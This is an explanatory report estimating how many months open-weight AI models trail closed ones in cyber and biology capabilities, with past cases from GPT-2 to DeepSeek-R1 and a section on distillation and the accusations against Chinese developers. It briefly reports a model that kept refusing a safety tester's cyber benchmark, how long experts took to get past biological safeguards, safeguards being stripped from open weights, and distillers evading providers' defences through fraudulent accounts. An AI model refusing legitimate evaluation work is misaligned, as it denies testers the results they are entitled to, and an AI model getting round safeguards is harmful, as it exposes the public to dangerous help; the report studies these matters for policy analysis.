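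Easy tests hide differences between the strongest models. Z.ai reported that its next model, GLM-5.3, scored 84.5% on CyberGym, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. CyberGym asks a model to crash a program by using a flaw that the test describes. Epoch AI suspects that leading models are already near the highest achievable score, partly because the instructions don't make clear that only the described flaw counts. On ExploitBench, where the best models still have room to improve, GLM-5.3 scored below both American models, according to Z.ai's own figures.

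Safeguards can also distort the comparison. SaferAI could not finish a cyber benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because the model kept refusing, according to The Next Web. If a tester counts refusals as failures, the closed model looks weaker than it is and the lag shorter than it is. UK AISI and CAISI avoided most of this problem in the K3 tests by using versions of the US models without their system-level safeguards.

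UK AISI noticed a similar split in general capability in 2025. Open-weight models trailed by about four months on the Artificial Analysis index and by up to eight months on tasks from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI models can complete. The institute suggests that developers trailing the leaders may train more heavily for well-known benchmarks, or that open-weight models may have more trouble with long tasks. The cyber results fit the second explanation better but don't rule out the first.

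### An index for cyber capabilities

Since single tests disagree this much, it makes sense to combine them. Epoch AI does so in its Cyber ECI, a version of its general index built from cybersecurity benchmarks. The method assumes that model *m* gets the following score on benchmark *b*:

**predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α_b (C_m − D_b)))**

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is the benchmark's slope, which sets how quickly scores rise as models improve. The slope is the main addition to CAISI's formula for single tasks. Epoch AI needs it because some benchmarks contain questions of similar difficulty, while others range from easy to very hard.

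The calculation has four steps.

1. Fit the formula to general benchmarks and 34 additional cyber benchmarks together, to estimate each benchmark's difficulty and slope.
2. Hold those values fixed and look only at the cyber scores. For each model, find the capability that makes the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones.
3. Rescale the results so that they are comparable with the general index.
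4. Repeat the fit on 2,000 resampled sets of results to find how uncertain each score is.

The rescaling in step 3 makes the Cyber ECI rise at the same overall pace as the general index, so the Cyber ECI cannot show whether AI is improving faster at cyberattacks than at other things. It can still give a lag in months, because rescaling does not change the models' order or release dates.

In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on this index, at the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Z.ai had first offered the model only to selected security partners, so a lag measured from that launch would leave out the time between the launch and the release of the weights.

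The index mostly measures the development of exploits. Only one of the roughly fifteen benchmarks in an early version from June 2026 was explicitly about defence. Finding unknown flaws in source code is a different skill, and in June Epoch AI found no benchmark for it that leading models hadn't nearly maxed out. The security startup AISLE claims that some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to showcase Mythos Preview. Recognising a flaw that someone has already singled out is easier than finding it in a large program, but the claim suggests that open-weight models may trail by less in discovery than in exploitation.

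A sudden jump at the frontier makes an average lag less useful. On the June version of the index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. If open-weight models keep following the trend at their usual distance, they will take longer than usual to match a model that far ahead of it.

Six months is a fair central estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities overall. The estimate should be nearer four months for short, self-contained tasks and seven or more for long attacks that a model carries out alone. These figures are close enough to the general lag that using six to eight months would have given roughly the right answer. But open-weight models already have some harmful capabilities, which withholding the next closed model cannot delay. Epoch AI reported in late October that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working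 exploits before users received the updates, at roughly $1,000 per exploit.

### What biological tests can and cannot show

There is no biological counterpart to UK AISI's cyber study. The institute has tested the biological and chemical skills of leading models since 2023, and its trends report shows when the frontier passed several milestones:

| What the best models could do | When they first did it |
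|---|---|
| Beat PhD-level experts on open-ended biology questions | early 2024 |
| Beat experts at solving problems with laboratory experiments | mid-2024 |
| Write laboratory protocols (step-by-step instructions) that graders judged feasible | late 2024 |
| Beat experts at solving laboratory problems from photographs | mid-2025 |

UK AISI does not name the models or give separate biology results for open-weight ones. Each date therefore marks only the start of a lag. To find the end, someone would have to run the same questions on successive open-weight models until one reached the same level.

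The general index at least suggests that some of these lags have ended. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored higher on it than GPT-5, released in August 2025. If biological skills kept pace with general ones, all four capabilities were available in open-weight models by spring 2026, and closed developers no longer delay access to them by withholding weights. This is least certain for the photograph problems, since open-weight models were still about seven months behind on Epoch AI's furniture photographs in September. A model could also have a high general score but weak laboratory skills if its developer had removed biological material from the training data.

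OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss gives a firmer figure, because OpenAI gave open-weight and closed models the same biology tests. Even after extra training in biology, gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had released in April 2025, just over three and a half months before gpt-oss. OpenAI also found that gpt-oss might add marginally to what existing open-weight models could do in biology, so none of the rivals it tested is likely to have reached o3's level either. The biology lag at that level was therefore more than three and a half months. The study gives no upper limit, because it doesn't show when an open-weight model caught up.

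SaferAI's tests are newer but much less precise. The Next Web, citing TechCrunch, reports that in these tests GLM-5.2 was "only a few months behind" GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. GPT-5.5 was about two months old when GLM-5.2 came out. If GLM-5.2 performed like a closed model from three months before GPT-5.5, its lag was about five months, which would be within or slightly below the general range. But "a few" could easily mean two or five, and the report does not separate biology from cyber.

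Science exams are too easy or too broad to measure the lag in biological capabilities. On GPQA Diamond, which covers biology, chemistry and physics, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 91%, Opus 4.8 at 91% and Mythos Preview at 93%. These scores are too close to the maximum to separate the models. On the olympiad questions in FrontierScience, which covers the same three sciences, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and GPT-5.5 scored 79.0%, with overlapping margins of error. Mythos Preview scored 83.0%, clearly ahead of GLM-5.2 but not of GPT-5.5. Both tests give little evidence of whether a model can help someone whose experiment has gone wrong.

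OpenAI uses more relevant tests on its own models. The GPT-5.2 system card, which describes the model's safety tests, lists evaluations of virology troubleshooting with images, open-ended questions about protocols, and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that scientists rarely write down). Running these evaluations on each leading open-weight model would measure the lag directly, which scores for closed models alone cannot do.

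Several other biological evaluations of open-weight models measure willingness to help rather than skill. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biological questions more often, and in more detail, than the US models it tested. But the test did not check whether the answers were correct, so a model could do badly by confidently describing something that would never work. SecureBio's comparison of 52 models measured whether they declined dangerous requests. SaferAI reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of its biology tasks. These results show that open-weight models are willing to help, which matters once they are capable, but they don't measure how many months the models lag behind closed ones in skill.

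Shanghai AI Lab (2025) sorted models into risk zones. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models it tested belonged in the yellow zone, one step above the lowest. It said any stronger claim would need detailed threat modelling and deeper assessment. Two models a year apart could fall into the same zone, so the zones can't be used to measure the lag either.

Experiments with people would come closest to measuring the capability that worries governments. UK AISI found that non-experts writing a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one if they used leading models than if they had only the internet. If 20% of the internet-only group had succeeded, about 54% of the AI group would have. Repeating such a study with an open-weight model every few months would measure the actual lag in biology, but recruiting participants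 and grading their work takes far longer than running a benchmark.

Whether a model is closed or open-weight may also matter more in biology than in cyber, because developers have put more work into biological safeguards than into most others. UK AISI tested two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get past the earlier system's biological safeguards and more than seven hours to get past the later one's. Users can strip such safeguards from an open-weight model, so a novice who could not get dangerous help from a well-protected closed model might get it as soon as an equally capable open-weight model appeared.

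Until someone publishes a proper comparison of open and closed models on biology, estimates have to use the general lag with a wider range. A lag under about four months looks too short given the gpt-oss study, although that evidence dates from 2025. The lag may also be longer than six to eight months. Biology tests such as UK AISI's are mostly private, and *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found longer lags on private tests. A range of four to twelve months seems defensible, with a central estimate of about eight. This is a judgement, and one good set of laboratory tests on both kinds of model could overturn it.

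### Biological design models

All these estimates concern general language models. Biologists also use specialised models that learn from the sequences and structures of proteins or DNA rather than ordinary text. Such a model might predict a protein's shape or propose a new protein that binds to a given target. Researchers use these models to develop drugs, vaccines and industrial enzymes, but some could also help a skilled attacker modify a biological agent.

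Many of these models have been open-weight from the start. Meta published the protein model ESM-2, the University of Washington's Institute for Protein Design published ProteinMPNN, and the Arc Institute published Evo 2, which works with DNA. Academic groups build many of the tools in this field and often publish the weights with their papers so that others can check and extend the work. For anything these models can do, both dates in the delay formula are the same, so the delay is zero whether or not Anthropic or OpenAI withholds the weights of its chatbots.

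There are exceptions. Google DeepMind has given the weights of AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins and other molecules fit together, only to academic researchers who apply for them. Developers can also limit what an open-weight design model learns, as Evo 2's did by leaving viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of its training data. Such decisions can delay a dangerous capability in design models, so anyone estimating the delay would need to measure a separate lag between restricted design tools and downloadable ones.

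Withholding a general model can still matter when an attacker needs both kinds. Design models are hard to use without training in biology, and a capable chatbot could help a less skilled person to operate them. UK AISI found that general models with access to search and other software could do parts of a standard DNA-design job, potentially reducing weeks of work to days, but could not yet do the whole job reliably. If a capability needs a design tool and a general model to run it, then:

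**date the combination becomes downloadable = the later of the two dates**

Suppose the design tool is already downloadable, the first closed model able to operate it appears in January, and an open-weight model with the same ability would follow in September. Withholding the closed model can then delay people who need a model to operate the tool by up to eight months, but it does not delay a trained biologist who can use the tool unaided.

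## Past cases: from GPT-2 to DeepSeek-R1

A lag of six to eight months is an average, and the lag for an individual model can be very different. Four pairs of models from 2019 to 2025 illustrate this variation. In each pair, one developer kept a leading model's weights private, and another later published an open-weight model that matched it by at least one reasonable test.

| Private model | Announced or released | Open-weight match | Weights published | Months | Test of matching |
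|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | OpenGPT-2 | 22 August 2019 | 6.2 | same size, similar scores at predicting text |
| GPT-3 | 28 May 2020 | BLOOM | 12 July 2022 | 25.5 | same size only |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 16.3 | unusual programming tasks, science questions |
| o1-preview | 12 September 2024 | DeepSeek-R1 | 20 January 2025 | 4.3 | public tests of mathematics, coding and science |

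Only GPT-2's lag falls within the six-to-eight-month range. GPT-3's lag was more than three times as long, and o1-preview's was shorter than all but the lowest averages.

### From GPT-2 to GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but withheld the largest version, which had 1.5 billion parameters (weights), because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce spam and fake news. It published a much smaller version the same day, larger ones in May and August, and the full model on 5 November. By then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two computer scientists from Brown University, had trained their own version with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They put its weights online in August, and it came close to the original on standard tests of predicting text.

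GPT-2 is the one case in which the delay from withholding is fairly clear. OpenAI had the model in February and said it was holding it back for fear of misuse, so February is a sensible guess at when it would otherwise have published. Two people released a copy for download in August, which makes the delay about six months. They were able to do this because OpenAI had described its method in a paper and the computing was cheap. OpenAI's staged release lasted almost nine months, but for the last two and a half anyone could have used the copy instead.

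GPT-3 was more than 100 times larger than GPT-2. OpenAI again described the design in a paper, but this time copying it took two years. In May 2022, Meta announced OPT-175B, a model of the same size, but gave its weights only to researchers who applied. Two months later, an international group of researchers published BLOOM, the first model of that size that anyone could download.

Size is a poor test of whether an open model has matched a closed one, though. BLOOM was about as large as GPT-3 but generally did worse in English, so the performance gap was still open in July 2022. Less than a year later, Meta reported that a version of LLaMA, whose weights then leaked, beat GPT-3 on most tests with less than a tenth of the parameters, so anyone watching only for equally large models would have missed it.

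The usual estimate of the open-weight lag for GPT-4 is 16 months, the time from its release until Meta published Llama 3.1 405B. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* credits that model with reaching GPT-4's level on the WeirdML tasks. Other tests give an earlier date. Epoch AI scored the June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 33% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Two open-weight models from April 2024, Mixtral 8x22B from the French company Mistral and Meta's Llama 3 70B, scored 33% and 38%, which would make the lag 13 months. In July, Llama 3.1 405B reached 51%, about level with the 49% of GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released ten weeks earlier.

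GPQA Diamond is a weak test at this level because each question has four options, so guessing gets 25%. The first three scores also have standard errors of more than three points each, so they don't show which of those models was best. The estimate from this case can't be narrowed further than 13 to 16 months.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

OpenAI's o1-preview was the first widely used reasoning model, meaning one that writes out a long chain of working before it answers. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) attributed its reasoning ability to large-scale reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward. OpenAI did not publish the training method, and it hid the model's working from users. Four months after o1-preview's release, DeepSeek published a comparable model and described in detail how it was trained in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

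1. DeepSeek started with V3-Base, the raw form of a model it had published in December 2024. V3-Base had learned to predict text from 14.8 trillion tokens, mostly in Chinese and English.
2. It trained V3-Base by reinforcement learning alone, on problems whose answers a computer can check. The result was a model called R1-Zero.
3. It collected a few thousand of R1-Zero's correct solutions, had people and another model rewrite them in a more readable style, and trained V3-Base on these starting examples.
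4. It ran reinforcement learning on this new model, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
5. It used the result to produce about 600,000 correct worked solutions, added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and trained V3-Base on the whole collection.
6. It ran a last round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded helpful and harmless answers.

Most of the reasoning ability came from stage 2. For each problem, the model wrote 16 answers. A program checked them by comparing the final answer with the known one for math problems, or by running the code against test cases for coding tasks. DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to judge the reasoning, because a model in training can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

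The training method, which DeepSeek calls group relative policy optimization, turns the rewards into a score for each answer:

**Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)**

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer *i*, and Aᵢ determines how strongly training reinforces that answer. Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, and the other 12 get 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so Aᵢ is +1.73 for each correct answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. Training then adjusts the weights to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, without anyone having to show the model how to solve the problem.

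If all 16 answers are wrong, they all earn the same reward and the model learns nothing about how to get the right one. The method therefore needs a base model that already gets some answers right. DeepSeek first tried it on two much smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, and saw no meaningful improvement on AIME, an American school mathematics contest. Those models tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer.

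The method worked very well with V3-Base. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training. Its answers also grew longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches, although DeepSeek had not rewarded either habit directly. But its solutions were hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese partway through.

The later stages mainly fixed such problems. The starting examples at first lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and the finished R1 reached 79.8%, only two points above R1-Zero. The gains were much larger in following instructions and in general conversation. In coding, R1-Zero outperformed 80% of human contestants on the programming site Codeforces, and R1 outperformed 96%.

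### What it cost

DeepSeek gave the cost of R1 in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed version that *Nature* published in September 2025. It assumed that each of its H800 chips rents for $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* gives the figures for the base model, based on the same price.

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
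|---|---|---|
| Base model (V3) | 2,660,000 | $5.3 million |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Producing the training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |

The last three rows add up to $294,000, which is the cost of turning V3-Base into R1 and about 5% of the total in the table. Many people mistook it for the cost of building R1 from scratch. In January 2025, before DeepSeek disclosed these costs, Epoch AI estimated that the same step cost about $1 million. Epoch AI had to guess how many answers the model generated per problem, and warned that its estimate could easily be too high or too low.

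Even the $5.6 million total covers only the final training runs, not salaries, overheads or experiments. DeepSeek did trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model before attempting the large one. It also tried rewarding individual steps of the reasoning and searching through possible solutions the way chess and Go programs search through moves, but ended up using neither method. A company repeating the work after January 2025 could have skipped those attempts, so its bill might have been lower than DeepSeek's even if its chips were no better.

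Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* compares R1's total cost with the tens of millions of dollars that people think rival models cost. The 5% matters more for the delay, because any developer with a base model as good as V3 could have added the new capability for a few hundred thousand dollars of computing, plus the cost of its failed experiments.

### What R1 matched and what it did not

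DeepSeek compared R1 with the version of o1 that OpenAI had given developers on 17 December 2024. That version was stronger than o1-preview.

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (school mathematics) | 79.2% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics problems) | 96.4% | 97.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) | 63.4% | 65.9% |
| Codeforces (share of human contestants beaten) | 96.6% | 96.3% |
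| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 48.9% | 49.2% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 75.7% | 71.5% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code in several languages) | 61.7% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (recalling obscure facts) | 47.0% | 30.1% |

Epoch AI counted 11 results that DeepSeek quoted for both R1 and o1, with o1 ahead on six. Two of those six are different ways of scoring Codeforces, so if we count it once, each model leads on five tests. DeepSeek took o1's scores from OpenAI's reports because it had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. Small differences between the two models' scores could therefore come from how each company ran the tests.

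R1's results on the 2025 AIME suggest that it had not simply memorised the answers. The exam took place after R1's release, so the questions could not have been in its training data. R1 solved 75% of them and o1 solved 80%, a difference of less than one question out of 15. V3, the ordinary model built on the same base, solved 22%.

R1 fell furthest short in recalling facts, which reinforcement learning on reasoning problems does little to improve. It scored 30% on SimpleQA, compared with 25% for V3. R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators. It was only seven points better than V3 at repairing software, and DeepSeek says it had done little reinforcement learning on such tasks because checking each attempt takes so long. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, R1 was the first really capable open-weight reasoning model on WeirdML but did not catch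 up with the closed ones.

The lag also depends on which version of o1 we start from. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September, it also published results for the unfinished o1. *OpenAI Forges Chains of Thought* reports that o1-preview reached the 62nd percentile of human contestants on Codeforces, while the unfinished o1, according to OpenAI, beat 89% of them. R1 therefore matched a stronger model than o1-preview, the usual comparison. Counting from o1's September results gives the same 4.3 months as counting from o1-preview, but counting from the December version that DeepSeek used gives only five weeks.

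The lag varies even more between individual tests. Alibaba's open-weight QwQ-32B-Preview, released in late November 2024, scored 50% on the 2024 AIME, above the 45% that OpenAI had reported for o1-preview. The lag on AIME was therefore two and a half months, compared with at least 11 months on WeirdML.

By the time DeepSeek released R1, a downloadable model roughly as good as o1, OpenAI had already announced a considerably better one. On 20 December 2024, a month before R1's release, OpenAI announced o3 and reported that it scored 88% on GPQA Diamond and 72% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with R1's 71.5% and 49.2%. *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning* noted at the time that OpenAI had not yet released o3 widely.

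### Why R1 took months and GPT-4 took more than a year

Differences in training compute may help explain why open-weight models matched o1 sooner than GPT-4. Matching GPT-4 required training a new base model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, with a wide margin of error, and that Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵. Llama 3 70B took more than a third as many as GPT-4. To match o1, DeepSeek needed less than two weeks of extra training on a base model it already had. R1-Zero took 198 hours on 512 chips, and the later R1 runs took about 80 more hours.

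GPT-2 and GPT-3 fit the same pattern. OpenAI described how it made both, but an outsider could copy GPT-2 for about $50,000, while copying GPT-3 required millions. Outsiders took six months to copy GPT-2 and two years to copy GPT-3. Four cases are too few to prove that cost explains the difference in delay, since much else changed between 2019 and 2025. In particular, far more companies had the chips, staff and money to train a leading model by the time of o1 than at the time of GPT-3.

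The other common explanation is that o1 showed everyone which approach worked. This is plausible, because a group that knows a method has succeeded elsewhere can commit more chips to it and give up less easily after early failures, but in DeepSeek's case it is conjecture. OpenAI's announcement left details unsettled, since DeepSeek still tried the two methods it later dropped. DeepSeek had also published its reinforcement learning method in early 2024, months before o1. Epoch AI concludes that DeepSeek developed most of R1's ingredients gradually over that year, and that most of the difficulty was in getting a good, cheap base model.

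DeepSeek might therefore have released something like R1 in early 2025 even if OpenAI had kept o1 secret. In that case, the 4.3-month gap reflects how close together two research programmes happened to finish, and is weak evidence of how long copying takes. Knowing when DeepSeek began its first large reinforcement learning run would help show whether it was copying o1 or working independently.

Knowing that something works also doesn't by itself explain the differences between the four cases. Other developers knew that GPT-3 worked and how OpenAI had built it, yet producing an open-weight model of that size still took two years. Such knowledge probably matters most when the remaining work is cheap, as it was for GPT-2 and perhaps for o1.

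A third possibility is that DeepSeek learned from o1's answers as well as from knowing that o1 existed. DeepSeek denies copying OpenAI's reasoning examples, according to Scientific American. This dispute is part of the wider question of distillation.

The likely length of a future delay depends on what a follower would have to redo. If a new capability comes from modest extra training on a base model that open-weight developers can already match, a delay of about four months is realistic. If it needs a larger base model than any of them has, the GPT-4 case suggests planning for a year or more, though training has become much cheaper since then.

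### After R1

Across the 17 benchmarks discussed earlier, the lag between open and closed models was shortest around R1's release and grew afterwards. The WeirdML results show a similar change. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, o3 moved the closed frontier further ahead in April 2025. DeepSeek improved R1 in May, but it still fell short of o1. By August, models from three other Chinese developers had roughly matched DeepSeek but not surpassed it.

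One likely reason is that the first round of reinforcement learning took unusually little computing. A program can check a mathematics answer almost instantly, but checking a repair to a large piece of software means running its tests. A long task also gives the model only one result after hours of work. As closed developers moved on to such tasks, followers may have needed more computing and more specialised training problems to keep up. This is also conjecture, but it fits the longer lags on long cyberattacks.

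R1 may be a poor guide to how long practical biology skills would take to copy. DeepSeek trained it on problems that included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions, about 31% of them in biology. Training on such questions can improve exam scores, but it gives a model no feedback on whether an experiment would work. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that future systems might use real biological or chemical reagents to check their answers. That would be far slower than checking mathematics, so a capability that depended on it would probably take longer to copy.

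### Selection effects

Lists of past cases are biased toward short lags because they include only gaps that have closed. A list made in January 2025 would have included o1-preview, with its lag of 4.3 months, and left out o3, which had no open-weight match. People also remember R1 because it was surprisingly fast, while few remember how long open-weight models took to match o1 on an obscure benchmark. Treating R1 as typical would therefore make estimates of the lag too short.

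Nearly all the evidence that open-weight models matched closed ones also comes from public tests, where the gap looks smaller than it does on private tests. DeepSeek tried to keep test questions out of its training data, removing about six million overlapping passages in mathematics alone. But according to the *Nature* version, this filter looks for identical runs of words and would miss a rephrased question. The 2025 AIME is reassuring about school mathematics, but most of the other results have no comparable check.

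The last difficulty is that GPT-2 is the only one of these models whose weights OpenAI withheld mainly for fear of misuse. OpenAI gave both commercial and safety reasons for offering GPT-3 only as a service. By the time of GPT-4 and o1, it had a large business to protect and would probably have kept those weights private even without safety concerns. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-4 also accounts for at most the 16 months of delay, because other companies kept their weights private too. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus scored 48% on GPQA Diamond in March 2024, well above GPT-4. If Anthropic had published those weights on release, a model at GPT-4's level would have been downloadable less than 12 months after GPT-4 came out, whatever OpenAI did.

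## How followers catch up: distillation, published methods and cheaper training

A company can reproduce much of what a closed model does without seeing its weights. It can pay for the model's answers and train its own model on them, a method called distillation. It can rebuild the closed model's methods from published research and from what former employees know. It can also wait, because the computing needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year. Keeping weights private makes some of these approaches harder but prevents none of them.

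### How distillation works

A typical project has four steps.

1. Write or generate prompts in the area the developer wants to improve, such as programming.
2. Send them to the closed model (the teacher) and save its answers.
3. Filter the answers, for example by running the code and throwing away whatever fails.
4. Fine-tune the developer's own model (the student), which means adjusting its weights until it is more likely to produce the answers that remain.

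For a prompt x and a teacher's answer made of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the fine-tuning in step 4 lowers this quantity:

**loss = −Σₜ ln p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)**

Here p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token, given the prompt and the answer so far. A token the student gave a 10% chance adds 2.3 to the loss, and one it gave a 90% chance adds 0.1. The calculation uses nothing from the teacher except its text.

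Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that in the original form of distillation, the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. Those probabilities carry more information than the one token the teacher chose, and anyone with the weights can compute them. Keeping the weights private therefore blocks the richest form of distillation but not the ordinary form, in which the student trains on the teacher's text.

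NDTV's *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and company documents, several of which describe using US models to train Chinese ones. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translated them with a cheaper OpenAI model. They then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples. OpenAI had released o1-preview two months earlier.

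What the student model learns depends on what its developer requests from the closed model. The student mostly picks up tone, format and instruction-following from ordinary conversation. It can learn ways of working through a problem from full written solutions or reasoning traces. The closed model can also grade the student's attempts, which makes reinforcement learning possible on tasks that no program can check. It can also invent new tasks for the student to practise on. Hiding the reasoning traces does not stop a follower that uses the closed model only for grading and new tasks, because that follower never copies the model's solutions.

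### From copying style to copying reasoning

Early attempts at distillation copied a model's style far better than its ability. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University made Alpaca by training the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated with OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The examples cost less than $500 and the training less than $100. In a small blind comparison, the team's own raters preferred Alpaca 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times.

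*The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) explained why such comparisons mislead. The researchers trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, mostly from ChatGPT. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests with right and wrong answers, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that closely resembled their training examples. Starting from a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data did not. The models had learned to sound like ChatGPT, and crowd workers often missed their factual errors.

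Two years later DeepSeek got a very different result. It fine-tuned smaller open-weight models on the 800,000 examples, mostly worked solutions, from R1's own training. Epoch AI lists the scores of the students built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5:

| Model | Parameters active per token | AIME 2024 | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
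| Student, 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

DeepSeek also ran large-scale reinforcement learning directly on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, without R1's examples, and that version reached only 47% on the AIME. For a model of that size, training on R1's examples worked much better than reinforcement learning alone.

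Both the examples and the base models had improved since 2023. Qwen2.5 was already fairly good at mathematics, and the examples trained it to apply that ability in longer reasoning. The smallest student scored 13 points below R1 on MATH but 51 below on the AIME, so a weak student still can't learn everything from a strong teacher's outputs. In a footnote, Epoch AI treats these students as having had access to R1's token probabilities, but DeepSeek's paper describes plain fine-tuning on text. If DeepSeek's description is right, customers of a closed model could do the same wherever the service shows them the model's reasoning.

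### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after R1 came out, according to Taipei Times (2026). In February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round its defences. Anthropic published its own accusations less than two weeks later and added to them during the year.

| Accuser and date | Accused | Claimed volume |
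|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | over 150,000 exchanges with Claude |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot | over 3.4 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | over 13 million exchanges |
| Anthropic, later in 2026 | Alibaba | about 28 million responses |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot | over 23 million exchanges |
| NSA, CISA and FBI, September 2026 | six Chinese developers | billions of tokens from several US companies' models |

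The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the Alibaba figure from eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, and Moonshot's September figure from Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax collected roughly 100 billion tokens, assuming about 10,000 tokens per exchange. DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion to train the models it distilled from R1. At 10,000 tokens each, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would come to 1.5 billion tokens, which is small but enough to matter if DeepSeek chose the prompts well.

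Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the developers allegedly went through resellers that spread requests across thousands of fraudulent accounts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning and asked it to write out the reasoning behind finished responses. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Distillation can therefore begin almost as soon as a model goes on sale.

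In an April 2026 memo described by ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios named China among the foreign actors running distillation campaigns. In July he wrote that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). Fable came out in June, so its answers could have helped only in the last weeks before K3's launch on 16 July. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had drawn on GPT systems (Axios, *White House draws new AI line on China*, 2026).

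In September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the broadest accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They call distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy and say it makes development times "significantly shorter", but their summary includes no figure. They also advise US companies to vary their models' responses, limit the depth of visible reasoning and quietly send suspected distillers to weaker models, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026).

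*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put any of the accused developers on its export blacklist over distillation. A 19 November rule on renting advanced US chips abroad may do more, though it targets access to computing power rather than distillation.

China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim about Kimi K3 and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries, according to CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a neutral technique that US companies also use and threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). A US official told Reuters that Chinese officials in private talks in Chengdu said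 they were open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing concrete.

Outsiders can check very little of this, because Anthropic attributes the campaigns using IP addresses, account metadata and payment patterns that only it and a few partners can see. The papers in the Reuters review are better evidence, since the researchers describe their own work. They show that Chinese developers and universities train on American models' answers, but not that anyone ran a covert campaign on the alleged scale.

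Some analysts compare the words and phrases that models tend to use to infer which models were trained on another's outputs. These comparisons suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give such comparisons because it has heard similar suggestions that Anthropic's models were trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

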